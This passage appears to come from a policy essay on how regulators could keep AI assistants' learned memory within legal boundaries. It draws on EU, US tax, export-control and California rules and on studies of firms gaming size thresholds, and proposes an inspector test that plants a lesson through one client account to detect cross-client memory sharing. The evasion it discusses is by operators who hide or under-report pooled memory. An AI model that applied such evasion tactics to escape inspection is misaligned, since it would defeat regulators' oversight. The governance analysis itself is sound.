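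Under a deployment rule, the inspector needs a list of applications, the settings and memory of each, and the contents of every update. Operators could leave things out of what they report, so a second source would help. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals for cloud providers to keep records and verify compliance. If the consultancy declared its applications separate, a provider could report that they were reading the same database. But *Beyond Training* warns that relying on large cloud providers would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A consultancy with its own servers could move its memory there, where the cloud provider couldn't see it.

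Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give another reason to keep inspecting after release. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, they argue that testing a model before release becomes less informative as more of its capability comes from the tools and software around it. Continual learning could weaken such tests further, so an inspector who approved the consultancy's assistant in January might know little about what it could do in June.

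A flow rule requires the most work from inspectors, who have to trace each lesson from the conversations behind it to the instances that use it. Scher and colleagues call for comparable access to large training runs. Governments would have to report all training code and data beforehand, and inspectors would examine them under supervision, with a log of what they opened and safeguards against copying. At the consultancy, inspectors would need access to 100,000 client conversations a day. Software could do most of the checking, but some clients would object even to that.

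Operators may also have no record of where each lesson came from. According to Ding and colleagues, systems with shared memory tend to specify who has access, but not how withdrawing permission takes effect or how changes spread. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) finds that few studies address access control, reversing changes or secure deletion. A legislature that wanted a flow rule would first have to require operators to keep records of each lesson's source.

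Without these records, an inspector could still test whether memory crosses between clients by planting a lesson. Posing as an employee of one client, she could teach the assistant the fix for a fault in an invented machine, then ask about the same fault through an account at another client. If the assistant knew the fix, the memory had crossed, regardless of the contracts or where the consultancy stored it. She could easily repeat the test every month. Its main weakness is that an assistant would pass if it shared lessons only after 200 people had confirmed them, unless the inspector had 200 accounts.

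## How other laws keep firms from redrawing their own boundaries

Competition, tax and export laws often apply only to companies of a certain size or with certain owners, and companies have long reorganized to escape them. Lawmakers have had decades to respond, and some of their methods could work for AI memory.

When these laws count a company together with its affiliates, the company usually takes on more duties, so it would rather be counted alone. An organization rule gives companies a reason to be counted together, because those that count as one may share a memory. A test designed to catch a company that divides itself on paper could therefore help separate companies that want to share a memory.

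### Gatekeepers and their services

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest search engines, app stores, social networks and similar services. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is very large and one of its services has kept at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. It treats companies linked by control as a single company. It defines control as the possibility of decisive influence, without setting a minimum percentage of ownership.

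Article 13 forbids a company from splitting its services by contract, technology or any other means to get under these thresholds. When the European Commission named the first gatekeepers in 2023, Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version had enough users. The Commission followed an annex to the Act, under which services of the same kind count as separate only if people use them for different purposes. It decided that Safari was a single browser because people use it for the same purpose on every device.

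The same test would suit the narrow reading of the deployment rule. The firm's assistant and its planning system would remain two applications even if the firm put them behind one login, because employees use them for different things. The test would do little to limit ChatGPT, because people use it for almost everything.

Article 5(2) comes closer to a memory rule. Unless a user consents, a gatekeeper may not combine her personal data from one of its listed services with data from its other services, or use the data in a service it provides separately, even though it owns all of them. The Act therefore applies its compliance test to the whole corporate group but restricts data sharing between individual services.

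This boundary and the per-user rule restrict almost entirely different uses of data. Suppose the buyer tells a gatekeeper's search engine about her dialysis. Article 5(2) would stop the company's shopping service from using that information without her consent, whereas the per-user rule would allow it. But Article 5(2) does not stop the search engine from pooling what it learns from all its users, which the per-user rule forbids. Article 5(2) would not restrict the router fix at all, because it isn't personal data.

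The best-known case under Article 5(2) was about consent. In November 2023, Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their data for advertising. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for not offering an equivalent service that used less of their data. Meta appealed, and in December 2025 the Commission acknowledged its promise to offer a new choice from January 2026. Reaching that point took two years, even though Meta had announced the practice to every user. It would be much harder to detect an assistant using one service's notes in another without telling users.

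Gatekeepers must also report planned mergers with companies that collect data, even when the merger is too small for ordinary review. Under a similar duty, the firm of 2,000 would have to notify a regulator of its plan to buy a supplier with 800 employees before it could combine the two memories.

### One employer under several names

American tax law has a more mechanical test. Under the Affordable Care Act, employers with at least 50 full-time employees must offer them health insurance or risk a penalty. A restaurant owner with 120 employees cannot avoid this requirement by splitting them among three companies of 40, because the Act uses section 414 of the Internal Revenue Code, which treats companies under common control as one employer.

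A parent company and its subsidiary count together if the parent owns at least 80% of the subsidiary. Companies that share human owners need a calculation. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be person i's shares of companies A and B. The companies are one employer if the same five or fewer people satisfy all three conditions:

Σaᵢ ≥ 80%, Σbᵢ ≥ 80%, and Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) > 50%.

Suppose Ann owns 60% of A and 40% of B, and Ben owns the rest of both. Their overlapping ownership is 40% + 40% = 80%, so A and B count as one employer. If Ann instead owns 90% of A and 10% of B, the overlap falls to 20% and the companies count as separate employers, although the same two people still own all of both companies.

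Professionals found gaps in such tests. In 1979, the US Tax Court accepted an arrangement in which a doctor's company had a pension plan that covered only him, while a partnership that the company half owned employed the staff. Owning half of the partnership did not count as controlling it. Congress responded in 1980 with section 414(m), which added a test based on how businesses work together. Under the current version, a company whose main business is managing another can belong to the same group without owning any of it. The Treasury may also write rules against avoidance through separate organizations, leased employees or "other arrangements".

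If a memory rule used the 80% ownership test, a group with three wholly owned subsidiaries could keep one memory. Fifty hospitals that each owned 2% of a joint company would not count as one unit with it, but they could still argue that their assistant worked for the joint company, and an ownership test can't settle whether it did. Section 414(m) is more promising because it depends on what the businesses do for each other, although Congress wrote it to find hidden employers rather than hidden exchanges of information.

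### From names to ownership in export controls

The US Commerce Department restricts exports to the foreign companies and other organizations on its Entity List. Until September 2025, the restrictions did not apply to a listed company's subsidiary if it was legally distinct and not on the list itself. The department explained in the Federal Register (2025) that this made it possible to evade the restrictions by setting up new companies. Officials then had to publish another rule to add each one.

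The department's new Affiliates Rule covers any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed ones. It adds their stakes together, so stakes of 35% and 15% are enough. It also applies down a chain of companies. If listed companies own half of company C, and C owns half of company D, the rule covers D too, although the listed companies' share of D is only a quarter. When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply.

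Exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and can be liable even for an honest mistake. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception before shipping.

The test depends on ownership, not control. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that a listed company could run another through board seats and management rights without automatically bringing it under the rule, as long as it owned less than half. The department treats such ties as a warning sign. Other laws set much lower thresholds. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Sales Limitation; Exception*, a procurement rule for veteran-owned small businesses, two companies can count as affiliated if the owners or managers of one hold 5% of the other.

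The Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks, so there is little evidence of how well it prevents evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, suspended it for a year in November 2025, after China agreed to suspend its own controls on rare earth minerals. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027, when the US-China trade truce is also due to end. A memory rule meant to slow AI improvement could become a bargaining chip in the same way, since governments would expect it to cost their companies money.

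### Following the computing power

Chinese companies also got round export controls in a way that did not involve ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies that could not buy the most advanced AI chips appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. Demand for chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours as data centres there sold computing power to China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), officials had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules.

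National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence for covered chips when a data centre anywhere gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and other restricted places. Access through an intermediary counts, and so does capacity spread over "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. A data centre may also need permission to start using chips it already has for a restricted customer.

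This is the closest of these laws to a flow rule, because it traces computing power to whoever benefits from it. A memory rule could treat memories as linked whenever lessons pass between them, regardless of who owns them. The four consultancies that send one another AI-written manuals would then be one unit even if they had no common owner. An operator that opened a private memory to other clients would need new approval, even though it had installed nothing new.

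The rule is too recent to show whether this works. Its history shows the risk of defining the restricted activity too narrowly. A restriction on selling chips left companies free, or apparently free, to sell the chips' computing power. Similarly, a rule that restricted only sharing notes might leave an operator free to use one client's notes to answer another client's questions.

### Revenue under California's SB 53

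California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advises developers to check both their models and their revenue, because the heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a frontier model developer whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

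An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law sets no ownership percentage for control. A company with $3 billion in revenue could not avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI research into a subsidiary with no revenue. The law relies on this definition to prevent such splitting and has no separate clause against it.

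SB 53 also counts computing power cumulatively. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A year of nightly updates would therefore be added together, while the treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* leaves unclear whether they would be. But the hypothetical firm's updates would add only 0.015% of the threshold a year, so it could train on its employees' conversations for centuries without coming near the threshold.

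The law does not restrict what affiliates may share. If a memory rule used the law's definition of affiliates to set the boundary that memory must stay within, all companies under common control could pool their experience, as they could under the wide reading of the deployment rule. The definition would be more useful for adding up how much experience a group had collected.

### What firms do near a threshold

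French companies take on several duties when they reach 50 employees. For example, they have to set up a works council with its own budget and follow a more elaborate procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) estimates what these duties cost, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France, it rose just below 50 employees and then dropped sharply, with more than twice as many manufacturers reporting 49 employees as 50. The drop persisted among much larger firms, which suggests that the duties add a cost for every additional worker, not just once. Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of this distribution that the duties had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of French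 GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

These estimates assume that firms really stay small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), writing for the Institut des politiques publiques, compared the headcounts firms gave on tax forms with social security records of individual employees. The spike at 49 was much smaller in the social security records, and they concluded that many firms had under-reported their workforce. If so, the duties did less damage to the economy than Garicano and colleagues estimated, but firms escaped them more often. However, the two sources count part-time and temporary workers slightly differently, which could blur a real spike, so some firms may still have held back from hiring.

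A cap on AI memory would be working if operators stayed just below it by collecting less experience, but not if they did so by reporting less. A regulator who saw many operators at 99% of the limit would need a second source of information to tell which had happened.

Other companies split up to stay under a size limit. When Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, it gave small companies easier treatment. In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Kazuki Onji (2009) found that companies clustered below the sales limit after the tax began, and he attributed this to larger companies dividing their businesses into separately incorporated parts. French courts had already dealt with this tactic in employment law. They can treat several companies as a single "economic and social unit" if the companies have the same management and related activities and their workers form one community.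 The test doesn't require a fixed ownership share. But it works partly because employees and unions want a works council and will go to court to get one. A consultancy's clients would have little reason to complain about a pooled memory, because they would gain from it.

In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) studied a special Spanish tax office that monitored companies with revenue above €6 million. Companies clustered just below that figure, especially in industries whose sales left a long paper trail. Companies whose sales were hard to trace had less to fear from the office, so they had less reason to avoid it.

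### Which tools would work for memory

The table applies each legal test to three arrangements that a memory rule would have to deal with. The last row adapts the idea of linked data centres to memories that exchange lessons.

| Test | A group with three wholly owned subsidiaries | Fifty hospitals that each own 2% of a joint company | Four companies with different owners that exchange AI-written manuals |
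|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive influence (Digital Markets Act) | One unit | Separate, unless the hospitals control it jointly | Separate |
| 80% ownership, with extra tests for shared owners and shared work (US tax law) | One unit | Separate | Usually separate |
| 50% ownership, with stakes added together (Affiliates Rule) | One unit | The joint company counts with its owners | Separate |
| Common control (SB 53) | One unit | Probably separate | Probably separate |
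| Shared workloads (remote-access rule) | One unit if they exchange lessons | One unit | One unit |

Counting companies together by ownership or control works well for a cap on total experience. If a company of 20,000 people divided itself among subsidiaries, any of the first four tests would put their memories back under one cap. The same tests work much less well for deciding who may share, because a company can join the unit by buying a stake. A drafter could deal with this by setting two ownership thresholds, such as 5% for counting companies towards the same cap and 80% for letting them share a memory. A company that owned 30% of a supplier would then have to fit both companies' memories under one cap while keeping them separate.

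Purpose tests carry over only in part to AI memory. Article 13(1) of the Digital Markets Act covers splitting services "in order to circumvent" the thresholds, so a company with a genuine business reason could dispute that it applies. Article 13(4) avoids that dispute by forbidding gatekeepers any behaviour that undermines effective compliance with their main duties. A similar clause could cover employees pasting an assistant's notes into a handbook, without anyone having to establish why they did it. But the clause would only work if the underlying duty were already clear. If a rule lets an organization pool whatever its assistant learns while working for it, a consultancy that rewrites its contracts may be following the rule rather than undermining it.

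The burden of proof is probably the most useful thing to borrow. A company that meets the thresholds in the Digital Markets Act is a gatekeeper unless it gives good reasons why it should not be. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that its high market value came mainly from its business in China, but the EU's General Court rejected its challenge in 2024. The burden can be met, as when the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing should not be covered. A memory law could similarly presume that applications with the same operator share what they learn, unless the operator shows otherwise.

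An operator with separate stores could do this by showing which keys open each one. Showing that a fine-tuned model had learned nothing from a certain client would be much harder, unless the operator had logged the training data from the start. One advantage of putting the burden of proof on operators is that it gives them a reason to keep that log. The law could also treat a memory of unknown origin as if it came from every client, much as an exporter who cannot establish who owns a customer may not simply ship the goods. Honest operators would then lose some useful lessons, including old ones whose source labels disappeared when the system condensed its notes.

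A boundary around AI memory would lack the records that these laws rely on. Shareholders make sure that someone records who owns a company, because they want their dividends and votes. Employees notice if they are missing from the payroll. Data centre operators record how much computing power each customer uses because they charge for it. Once a lesson no longer mentions the customer it came from, nobody has a similar reason to record where it goes. An employee of one consultancy could read a procedure that its assistant had worked out and describe it in her own words to another consultancy's assistant, without changing either company's share register, contracts or invoices.

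A legislature can require operators to log each lesson's source, but businesses don't otherwise need those records, and an operator who wanted to pool lessons in secret could leave entries out. Judging by the Spanish companies, operators might not bother to restructure if inspectors had no other way to trace lessons, since it would be cheaper to share the memory and report that they hadn't.
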